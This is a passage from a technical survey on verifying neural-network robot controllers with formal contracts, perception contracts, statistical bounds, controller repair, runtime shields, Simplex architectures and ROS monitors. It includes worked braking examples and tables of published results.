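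RoboChart models, by contrast, describe the messages in detail but leave out the vehicle's motion, for which the RoboStar group has a separate notation. Attala and colleagues contrast their approach with the more common one, which combines the software, the robot and its surroundings in a single model. Their own models stay closer to the structure of the software but cannot show that a car will stop in time.

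The difference matters when software freezes. In the dL model of the braking car, motion ends after T seconds unless the controller runs again, so the model contains no late decisions. A real car would keep following its last command. Suppose the gap is 16 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the network commands an acceleration of 0.8 m/s², which the contract allows. If the next command comes after one second instead of half a second, the closing speed is 10.8 m/s and the gap is 5.6 m. The car needs 11.7 m to stop, so it crashes even though the network met its contract.

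A dL proof can have a related problem. The formula [α]φ concerns only runs that exist, so it is true of a controller whose test rejects every command. Such a controller resembles the design called miracle. This can't happen in the braking example, because full braking is always allowed and a network always produces some output.

### A derived condition as a reactive contract

The braking contract is already a design, so it can also become a reactive contract. Let the network receive the events gap.d and closing.s and send the event command.a. The contract for one cycle would be:

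- **Precondition:** the trace does not contain a gap d and a closing speed s for which d ≤ 0 or s² > 2Bd.
- **Pericondition:** the network is waiting for the gap or the closing speed and does not refuse it, or it has received both and does not refuse some command a that the design allows.
- **Postcondition:** the trace is ⟨gap.d, closing.s, command.a⟩, and the design allows a.

The precondition meets the theory's rule for the same reason that an operating range does. A network that satisfies the design also satisfies this contract, because the network's general reactive contract guarantees that it accepts both inputs and then offers its output. The translation is therefore straightforward for one cycle.

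Neither the York papers nor the work on dL and Vehicle includes a theorem that connects such a contract to the robot's motion. Such a theorem would have to show that if every component meets its reactive contract, and each command reaches the motors within T seconds, then the whole system stays within the control envelope. The York group can already prove the first kind of assumption, but proving the second requires traces that record time, which their models of neural controllers do not yet have.

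Isabelle would be a natural place to prove such a theorem. It already contains the theory of reactive contracts and several formal theories of hybrid systems, including dL, and Vehicle can export a network's contract to it.

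## What can a contract say when there is no controller to compare with?

The contracts so far all concern numbers with a known physical meaning, such as an angle or a gap in metres, and a reference controller or a safety proof supplied a formula for the output. A camera network receives pixels. The York group excludes such networks from its method because nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a formula over pixel values.

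Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, trace the problem to the camera, which produces different pictures of the same street corner at dawn, in rain or with a dirty lens. Nobody can formally describe the exact set of pictures that belongs to one situation, so a verifier has no defined region of inputs to search.

Engineers can still name the information the network lacks, such as the pedestrian's true position. Most partial answers therefore let the contract mention the true state of the world, although the network never receives it. Such a contract covers the camera and the network together. A proof can show what follows for the robot if the contract holds, but only tests can show that the camera and network meet it.

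### Local robustness

One property does without the true state. A network is locally robust at a picture c if small changes to the pixels do not change its answer. As a design, with x for the input picture and δ for the largest allowed change, this is

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i ⊢ answer' = the network's answer for c.

This is an ordinary verifier query, and the image benchmarks in VNN-COMP are mostly of this kind. But the design compares the network only with itself, so a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust. If a person has labelled c and the network agrees with the label, robustness extends the correct answer to nearby pictures, but not to pictures that resemble none of the labelled ones.

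"Nearby" also has a narrow meaning here. A row of six pixels that shows a white line on a dark road might have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. If the camera turns slightly, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Two pixels have each changed by 1, which is 255 times the limit of 1/255 in one of the benchmarks. Raising δ to 1 would include this change, but also every other possible picture.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers movements of objects in the scene instead of pixel changes. The method first calculates linear bounds on each pixel for a range of movements, then passes these bounds through the controller and the robot's motion to find the states the robot can reach. This covers changes that a real camera would see. However, the method needs a formula that computes the image from the robot's state. Such formulas exist for simple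 or simulated scenes but not for a busy street.

### Contracts on the error of an estimate

Many camera networks only estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the centre of the lane, and a conventional controller steers the robot using the estimate. Astorga and colleagues define a perception contract for this arrangement. It is a set of pairs of true and estimated values for which the robot stays inside its invariant when it acts on the estimate.

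For example, suppose the halving robot from the earlier sections must stay between −1 and 1. It is at position p, a camera network estimates its position as p̂, and the controller moves it by −0.5p̂. The next position, p − 0.5p̂, is in range exactly when p̂ lies between 2p − 2 and 2p + 2.

| True position p | Estimates that keep the robot in range | Error that is safe in both directions |
|---|---|---|
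| 0 | −2 to 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

A simple contract that follows from this table is

|p| ≤ 1 ⊢ |p̂' − p| ≤ 2 − |p|.

The network may make larger mistakes in the middle than at the edge. A single limit for all positions would have to be 1, so it would reject some networks that are safe.

For a real vehicle, Astorga and colleagues search for the contract automatically. A learning program proposes a formula that includes every pair of true and estimated values in a set of labelled pictures. A logic solver then checks whether every pair the formula allows preserves the invariant, and returns a counterexample if one does not. The researchers used this method for a lane-following car and for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

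### An aircraft that lands by camera

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies perception contracts to a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the runway. A network finds key points of the runway in each picture, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. For each true state, the contract gives a centre and a radius, and the estimate must lie within that radius of the centre. The centre can differ from the true value, which allows for systematic error.

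They learned the centre and radius from simulated pictures, choosing a radius large enough to cover a given share of the errors. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true share is at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) below the share measured on n pictures. Keeping this gap within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 pictures, and they used 40,000.

A reachability tool then calculated where the aircraft could go if its estimates satisfied the contract. When part of this region lay outside the approach corridor, the algorithm split the set of starting states, removed some lighting conditions, and learned a new contract. The researchers repeated the experiment with a drone that flies through a series of gates.

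| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions that varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The search found conditions a person might not have thought to test. At certain angles, the sun made the image too bright for the network to find the runway's key points in ordinary daylight, but helped the network in dimmer light.

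The safety theorem assumes that every estimate is within the contract, but in the 30 safe landings, only 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were. That is roughly 14 violations per landing, so the theorem does not cover a typical landing. Every landing still stayed in the corridor, probably because later estimates corrected the occasional bad one. To cover these landings, a theorem would have to allow a limited number of bad estimates in a row.

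Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the test, but the learning algorithm fits the contract to the same pictures it then counts. Testing the contract on a fresh set of pictures would avoid this problem.

### Later perception contracts

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound errors, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In the basic form of the method, an engineer measures the error on 99 test cases and sorts the results. The next error then has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest, provided the next case comes from the same distribution as the tests.

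If a single error bound covers the whole state space, large errors in one part weaken the safety guarantee everywhere. Waite and colleagues let the bound depend on the robot's state. On a small benchmark in which a car has to climb a hill, this gave tighter safety guarantees than time-dependent bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to systems with more state variables. When the set of possible states touches several regions with different bounds, the analysis splits into a separate case for each region. The new version merges cases whose sets overlap, so it can verify systems that previously produced too many cases.

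*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lyapunov function in place of an invariant. If the function decreases for every estimate the contract allows, the robot also settles at its target. The paper uses this to find the range of light and weather in which a vision-based system remains stable.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the contract in reverse while the robot is running. Given an estimate, a second network predicts a set of states that the car might really be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In simulation, a car with ordinary camera networks failed in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, and the correction made 33 of them safe. In each of the other 12, the true state was outside the predicted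 set at some point.

### Which mistakes matter on a taxiway?

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the contract without looking at the network. Its example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

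The model is a finite-state machine that combines the controller and the aircraft. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the middle or on the right, and points left, straight ahead or right. This gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. An algorithm works backwards from the error states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the perception system. The aircraft is safe in this model if and only if the perception system satisfies that assumption.

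The controller has just three commands, and each of them results from three of the nine estimates. Many wrong estimates are therefore harmless:

| True state | Commands that keep the aircraft safe | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Left or straight on | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the network's estimate may be that the aircraft is in the middle and pointing right. This position is wrong, but the controller still turns left. In physical units, the row becomes a design-like rule: if the true distance is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right and the true heading is more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the estimate must be one of the three that lead to a left turn. Engineers can test this rule on single labelled pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses such rules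 to work out requirements for the network.

The result holds for the model, in which the aircraft either stays in its cell or moves exactly one cell to the side. The middle cell is 5.4 metres wide, which is too coarse for some requirements. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), for instance, Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Finer grids are possible. With 101 positions, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states, and the algorithm took 82 seconds.

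These rules depend on the true state, which the aircraft may not be able to determine while it taxis. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated an assumption about the estimates alone, which can be checked at run time. It is much stricter, because it must rule out any sequence of estimates that could be dangerous for some true state. They used error rates from 11,108 pictures to calculate the probability that the network would violate this assumption. For both versions of TaxiNet, the probability approached 1 as the journey became longer.

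The weakest assumption resembles a reactive contract because it describes permitted traces, in which true states and estimates alternate. But it has no refusal sets, so a perception system that never sends an estimate would satisfy it. The York group's general contract for networks would supply the refusal sets if it were extended to TaxiNet's convolutional layers.

### Combining proofs with tests

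Only tests can support the perception half of these arguments, so their results have to be combined with proofs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this. A contract in ScenicProver is a pair of formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G, in an extension of linear temporal logic. A trace is a finite sequence of states of the robot and its surroundings, and it satisfies the contract if A implies G.

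Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, defines how likely each situation is. Every contract then has some probability of holding, and each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on it:

- A proof checked in Lean gives a bound of 1.
- A set of simulations gives a bound at a chosen confidence level, from a standard formula for success rates.
- An engineer can also assume a bound, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

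If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, and the confidence in this bound is the product of the two contracts' confidence levels.

The main case study is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. The car measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is assumed to be accurate when the other car is wide enough, and the laser is assumed to be accurate in clear weather. When both are accurate, so is the median. For example, if the radar and laser report 20.0 and 20.1 metres and the camera reports 35, the median is 20.1. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, so Vin and colleagues could use all their simulation time on the other 65%.

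| Contract | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The distance is accurate to 0.1 m | Proof for some scenes, simulation for the rest | 95.59% |
| The controller brakes fully when the car is too close | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount | Assumption | 99% |
| The car stays more than 5 m behind | All of the above, and an assumed accurate speedometer | 94.59% |

The last figure is 95.59% + 99% − 100%, and its confidence level is 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8%. When the researchers tested perception in all scenes, without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave only 91.55%.

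The published counts cast doubt on the higher figure. In the test of all scenes, the distance was wrong in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. In the test of scenes without the sensor guarantees, it was wrong in 197 of 3,643, or 5.4%. If it were never wrong in the remaining 35% of scenes, the overall error rate would be about 3.5%, and the gap between that and the measured 6.1% is too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may have failed to meet their assumed guarantees, in which case 94.59% is too high, or the two tests may have sampled different scenes.

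In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. All the simulations succeeded, and the lower bound rose from 99.61% with tests alone to 99.81% with proofs added. People spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the car, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs in both cases.

Neither case study contains a trained perception network. The car's "camera" is the true distance plus random noise, and the drone's position sensors work similarly. The method only requires that a component can be run, so it should also work with a real network, but the published numbers are not evidence about one.

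All the simulation results also depend on the simulator. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for removing space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Tests on real hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

### What a probability does to the logic

A design's guarantee holds for every input its precondition permits, whereas a statistical guarantee holds only for most cases drawn from a particular distribution, with a small chance that the tests were misleading. This difference changes several rules engineers rely on when using contracts.

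A network that meets a design for all inputs from 0 to 1 also meets it for inputs from 0.4 to 0.5, but a probabilistic guarantee may not carry over to a smaller region. If fog makes up 5% of drives, a perception system that is right in 95% of drives could be wrong in every foggy one. ScenicProver's definition can hide this failure because it counts a trace that violates the assumption as satisfying the contract. The contract "in fog, the distance is accurate" would then hold with a probability of 95% even if the distance were never accurate in fog. To learn how the system performs in fog, an engineer needs the probability among foggy drives only.

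Twenty proved contracts can be combined without weakening the guarantee, but if each contract holds only with a probability of 95%, the rule for combining them gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability that all twenty hold.

The probability of a bad estimate on one picture differs from the probability of a bad estimate during a whole journey. If 99.9% of estimates are good and the errors are independent, a journey with 1,000 pictures has only a 37% chance of having no bad estimates.

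When engineers change the controller, a proved contract for a network remains valid, but a statistical one may not, because the new controller takes the robot to different places, where the camera captures different images.

High probabilities also take many runs to demonstrate. After n runs without a failure, the lower bound on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The drone's 1,752 runs give a bound of 99.61%, and a bound of 99.9999% would take about 6.9 million runs.

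UTP has a way to write probabilities into a design. In 2004 He Jifeng, Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver extended designs to programs that make random choices. The final observation of such a program is a probability distribution over final states, written prob', instead of a single state. A contract for a distance estimate with error e could be

true ⊢ prob'(|e'| ≤ 0.1) ≥ 0.95.

Researchers at York later formalised this theory in Isabelle. The theory describes programs that start, make random choices and terminate, so it has the same limitation as ordinary designs. It has no traces, refusal sets or pericondition, and cannot describe a component that waits for the next picture. It also treats the program's probabilities as known and cannot express a confidence level. A reactive version would have to define, among other things, what it means for a component to refuse an event with a given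 probability.

### Robots that follow instructions

Some newer robots use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the robot's actions. It has no separate position estimate that a perception contract could limit, and it usually has no reference controller.

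In their October 2026 agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote" and note that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify. They recommend using the model to build an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions, and leaving decisions to software that people can analyse. The contract then belongs at the boundary between the model and that software, where it specifies the conditions in which the description should be reliable, how large its errors may be, and what the model should report when it is unsure.

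Zheng and colleagues point out that writing down such a contract does not guarantee anything by itself. The work they cite has reached different stages for different parts of a robot:

| Part | Contract or requirement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network that estimates a position | Limit on its error | Tested; researchers have proved what follows for the robot |
| Small neural controller, such as for emergency braking | Safety of the closed loop | Proved for a model of the vehicle |
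| Behaviour tree with neural parts | Safety and progress, in temporal logic | Methods for proofs exist |
| Step from pictures to a description of the scene | Objects, relations and uncertainty must be preserved | Proposed |
| Complete driving software | Traffic rules, and scenarios from accident reports | Tested in simulation |
| General-purpose foundation model | None for its behaviour as a whole | Long-term goal |

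Even a precise requirement can hide the perception problem. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of formal specifications for learned robot controllers. One of its examples is an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, visit the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Linear temporal logic expresses this in one line, but the formula relies on a function that decides, for each state, whether the conference room is occupied. In a simulated building, that function is part of the model. A real robot would probably have to use a camera network, which would need its own contract.

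Some instructions in ordinary language are easier to turn into formal contracts than others. Zheng and colleagues mention "maintain a safe distance" and "select a safe landing site". The first can become an inequality like the one for the braking car, and that inequality applies to any network that sends the commands, including a foundation model. It still requires a measurement of the gap, which radar can supply. The second depends on recognising water, power lines and people from the air, so researchers can check most of its meaning only by testing.

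## What can be done when the proof fails?

An attempt to prove that a network meets its contract can fail in three ways. The verifier may find a counterexample, which shows that the network breaks the contract. It may run out of time without settling whether the network meets the contract. Or the engineer may have no query to run, because the contract depends on something that the network's inputs do not define, such as whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

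After finding a counterexample, the engineer can change the network, or exclude the failing region from the contract's precondition and let a different component take over there. Teuber and colleagues took the second approach when they left the smallest gaps between cars to an emergency brake.

A controller that fails closed-loop certification may still be safe, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. A timeout is not evidence that the network is unsafe. A partial proof is still useful. If a verifier has split the inputs into boxes and proved most of them safe, only the remaining boxes need protection while the robot runs. Kresse and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Corsi and others that uses verification in this way.

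In the third case, neither retraining nor a faster computer produces a proof, because there is no defined question. The engineer can still restrict the robot's commands using measurements that the network does not receive. For example, a network might drive a car from camera images while a separate check restricts its commands using the distance measured by a radar.

### Retraining on counterexamples

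The simplest way to change a network is to add the failing inputs, paired with better outputs, to the training data, then retrain the network and verify it again. Teuber and colleagues needed two rounds of this for their cruise controller. But retraining can change the network's behaviour on any input, so it may introduce new failures, and the cycle of training and checking may never end.

It can also be hard to tell which output was wrong. In the earlier braking example, the fatal command was an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 16 metres, more than two seconds before the cars would touch. Retraining has to change that command, because training the network to brake just before the collision would not help.

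### Repairing individual commands

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, searches backwards for the command that has to change. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. The researchers trained controllers of this kind from small look-up tables, which form an exact digital circuit. The method does not cover the ReLU networks of the earlier sections. A repair has four steps:

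1. Calculate the reachable states, one control cycle at a time, until some of them lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different command that keeps the robot safe for one cycle. If there is none, go back one cycle and look for commands that keep it safe for two, and so on.
3. Choose one command for each cell so that every failure found so far has a safe continuation. A constraint solver does this, because two failures may need different commands in the same cell. It tries to stay close to the original controller.
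4. Recalculate the reachable states from the first cycle that the change could affect.

The finished repair is a list of corrections to the controller's output in certain cells. In every other cell, the controller gives the same command as before.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe for the number of cycles checked, or for unlimited time if the reachable set has stopped growing. They also prove that the procedure ends, although it may return "unknown".

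The first test of ReachECO was the cruise control problem from Teuber and colleagues. The five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired and certified all five for unlimited time, and none crashed in simulation afterwards. Average reward, the score used in training, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A collision subtracts 2,000 points, so most of the gain probably comes from avoiding crashes.

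The next table compares methods on this problem. Some require knowing in advance from which states braking can still prevent a crash. The last column gives the share of states in which the controller's command changed.

| Method | Needs the braking boundary | Certified | Time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
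| Retraining the look-up-table controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network, checked by NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 29 min | 48% |
| Local patches to a ReLU network | Yes | NCubeV could not check it | 88 s | 1% |
| Retraining a ReLU network with a reward for keeping its distance | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ReLU network crashed less often than most of the look-up-table controllers to begin with. Repair and retraining started from the same controllers, and repair changed far fewer commands.

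The second problem was spacecraft docking, which no tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition could verify for the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues certified three of their own controllers for a larger set of starting states, covering the whole run until the spacecraft docked. One controller needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which had failed in 24% of simulated runs from that starting set, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Reward did not fall for any of the three. These results do not show whether the competition's own network is safe.

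In the third problem, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision in the third cycle. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells, so the repair may have removed a rare danger, or it may have changed safe commands only because the bounds were loose.

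All three problems have at most four state variables. The search also becomes slow when the wrong command comes many cycles before the failure. For cruise control with gaps of up to 30, repair took 163 seconds when the program had to search ahead for the danger each time, and 3 seconds when it had the braking boundary.

### New obstacles

A proof can also stop applying once the robot is in use, for example when someone puts an obstacle in its path. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the controller and its barrier certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both for that box. Finally, they check the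 robot's movements into and out of the box.

The method succeeded on four benchmarks with five new obstacles each, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a robot avoiding five more obstacles will often need a longer route.

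### A guard around the network

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and check each command before it reaches the motors. A shield passes the command if the contract allows it and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The ModelPlex formula for the braking car can serve as this check.

Let x be the robot's state, n the network's command and b(x) the command of a simple backup controller. Let safe(x, a) be the condition that the contract places on a command a, and let P(x) be true of the states in which the backup can be relied on. The guarded component is then the design

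P(x) ⊢ (safe(x, n) ∧ a' = n) ∨ (¬safe(x, n) ∧ a' = b(x)).

It should refine the contract P(x) ⊢ safe(x, a'). The preconditions are the same, so the first condition for refinement holds. For the second, there are two cases:

- If safe(x, n) is true, the output is n, so safe(x, a') is true.
- If safe(x, n) is false, the output is b(x). The proof then needs one fact about the backup, which is that P(x) implies safe(x, b(x)). With this fact, safe(x, a') is again true.

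The network's function F does not appear in the argument, and n can be any number. The guarantee therefore holds even if the network is retrained, is too large to verify, or steers from camera images.

A safe command keeps the robot safe over time only if it also leads to a state in which P is true again. The braking contract has this property. At a gap of 16 metres, the guard rejects the network's commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² because the limit is 0.87 m/s², and the car brakes fully instead. Half a second later, the gap is 11.6 metres and the closing speed is 7.5 metres per second. The network now commands braking of 3.4 m/s², which the guard accepts.

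The proof assumes that the network sends some command. If the network freezes, a guard that waits for the network's command freezes too, so the guard needs its own timer and must use the backup's command when the time runs out. The network must also be unable to interfere with the guard's software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) meets both requirements with two isolated virtual machines on one chip. One runs the network under Linux. The other handles the sensors and motors, runs the guard and backup, and can use an operating system with predictable timing.

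### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement combines an advanced controller without a safety proof, a simple backup controller with one, and a decision module that selects between them. A shield can replace a single command and accept the next one, whereas the Simplex backup stays in control until it has brought the robot back to a comfortably safe state. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

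Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The advanced controller is a network that learned by imitation. The backup steers towards a point a short distance ahead on the path. Before the robot drives, reachability analysis finds the states from which the backup can return it to the path without breaking the 1-metre limit. Control then works as follows:

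1. The decision module predicts where the network's command would take the robot.
2. If a backup can recover from the predicted state, the network keeps control, and the module remembers which backup that was.
3. If none can, the backup from the previous cycle takes over. It can still recover, because the module checked this state one cycle earlier.
4. The network gets control back only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. This prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, which could itself make the robot unstable.

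The decision module must store which controller is active, so a reactive contract for the whole system needs a state variable, even though the network has no memory.

On the real robot, the arrangement kept the vehicle safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

### What a guard costs

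The hard part of the proof is proving the fact about the backup. That fact must hold in every state the guard allows, so the guard has to act while the backup can still help.

For simple backups, engineers can calculate the states from which the backup can recover. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. For a rover, they instead set limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. Such limits are easier to choose, but they do not by themselves show that the backup can always recover.

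If engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the robot stays safe but the backup takes over too early. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating a separate region for each range of bends in the path, so that the decision module considers only the bends just ahead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies another source of unnecessary interventions. The guard checks only whether the backup could take over next. For example, if a network is about to steer around a parked car and the backup can only brake, the guard will stop the manoeuvre as soon as the car is too close for the backup to brake in time, even if the network would have steered past safely.

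A guard also depends on correct measurements. Suppose the true gap to the car in front is 15 metres, but the sensor reports 16. The guard then accepts an acceleration of 0.8. After half a second the gap is 9.9 metres, and the car needs 10.8 metres to stop. If engineers know that the error is at most 1 metre, the guard can subtract 1 metre from every reading, and in this case it would allow only braking. The design's precondition must state this limit on the error.

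*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a guard may fail together with the network if both rely on the same corrupted camera images or map. The guard for a neural network that uses camera images should therefore use a different sensor where possible.

Finally, interventions can make the robot perform worse. In the braking example, the guard replaced an acceleration of 1 with full braking, although an acceleration of 0.8 would have been safe. Some guards instead choose the allowed command closest to the network's. Jäger and colleagues note that this requires an optimisation in every cycle, which may not finish in time. They also note that the correction can switch on and off rapidly near the limit and wear out the motors.

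Lv and colleagues measured a shield's effect on performance in two of their benchmarks, with 200 runs for each number of new obstacles. The repaired controllers succeeded in every run.

| Benchmark | New obstacles | Interventions in 200 runs | Success with the shield | Reward with the shield | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 622 | 100% | 56.14 | 57.10 |
| B1 | 2 | 972 | 100% | 53.96 | 55.37 |
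| B1 | 3 | 1,354 | 97% | 51.30 | 54.59 |
| B2 | 1 | 241 | 100% | 94.83 | 95.11 |
| B2 | 2 | 270 | 100% | 94.12 | 94.89 |
| B2 | 3 | 389 | 99% | 93.05 | 94.70 |

The shield's reward was between 0.3% and 6% lower than the repaired controller's. The shield also took more computing time in total because it repeated its checks on every run. Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited to obstacles that soon disappear, since a lasting repair would be wasted on them.

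*PA-SaR* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue robot whose shield replaced about 37% of the learned controller's commands. The shield greatly reduced harm but did not eliminate it. The proof did not apply because the robot's imperfect perception could make x wrong, and b(x) could be unsafe because the backup did not have to respect the shield's limit on entering vulnerable terrain. Another version switched permanently to the backup after 40 steps without exploring anything new. In that version, the backup supplied about 65% of the commands, and some searches still missed their deadline.

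### Monitors for ROS robots

A monitor only reports that a component has broken its contract. This is useful when no safe substitute command exists, or when the component does not send commands at all. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, generate monitors for robots that use ROS, a widely used software framework. A ROS program consists of nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. Each node gets a contract with an assumption A about its inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs:

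if the inputs satisfy A, then eventually the outputs satisfy G.

Engineers can derive properties of the whole robot by combining its nodes' contracts, using rules similar to the law for running one design after another. They then check each node with whatever method suits it. For example, they might prove a planner correct but only test a neural network that classifies images. A conclusion about the whole robot then depends on an unproved guarantee, so the monitors serve as a backup in case that guarantee fails.

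The main case study is a simulated rover that measures radiation at a series of waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The rover has no neural node, but it shows how the method works. One guarantee of the decision-making node is that if the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the node commands an inspection there. The VANDA tool translates this guarantee into a monitor that reads the messages about position, inspections and commands. Over 30 runs, the monitors added negligible time to the mission.

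The navigation node shows why a tested node still needs a monitor. In 47 simulated trips, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 centimetres from its goal, and Luckcuck and colleagues accepted the node because this average was within their tolerance of 25 centimetres. But on the worst trip, the rover stopped 43 centimetres away. A monitor with the same tolerance would have reported that trip.

A monitor's alarm shows that an output violated G, but not that the node broke its contract, because the contract requires G only if the inputs satisfied A. VANDA's monitors check only guarantees. If a bad input came from another monitored node, that node's monitor should also have raised an alarm, which points to the real cause. If it came from the surroundings, such as fog in front of a camera, no monitor reports it. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest separate monitors for assumptions about the surroundings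 as future work.

The word "eventually" also limits what a monitor can detect. A node that has sent nothing for an hour has not broken its contract, because it could still answer later. To detect a frozen node, engineers would have to replace "eventually" with a deadline.

A monitor can check a learned perception node's guarantee only if the guarantee concerns values that appear in messages. For example, it can check that the distances reported by a camera network and a radar agree to within a metre, but not that the camera network's distance is within 0.1 metres of the truth, because no message contains the true distance. An alarm then shows that at least one of the two is wrong, but not which. If engineers later establish that the camera network was at fault and that its inputs satisfied the assumption, the recorded image is a counterexample that they can add to the training data.
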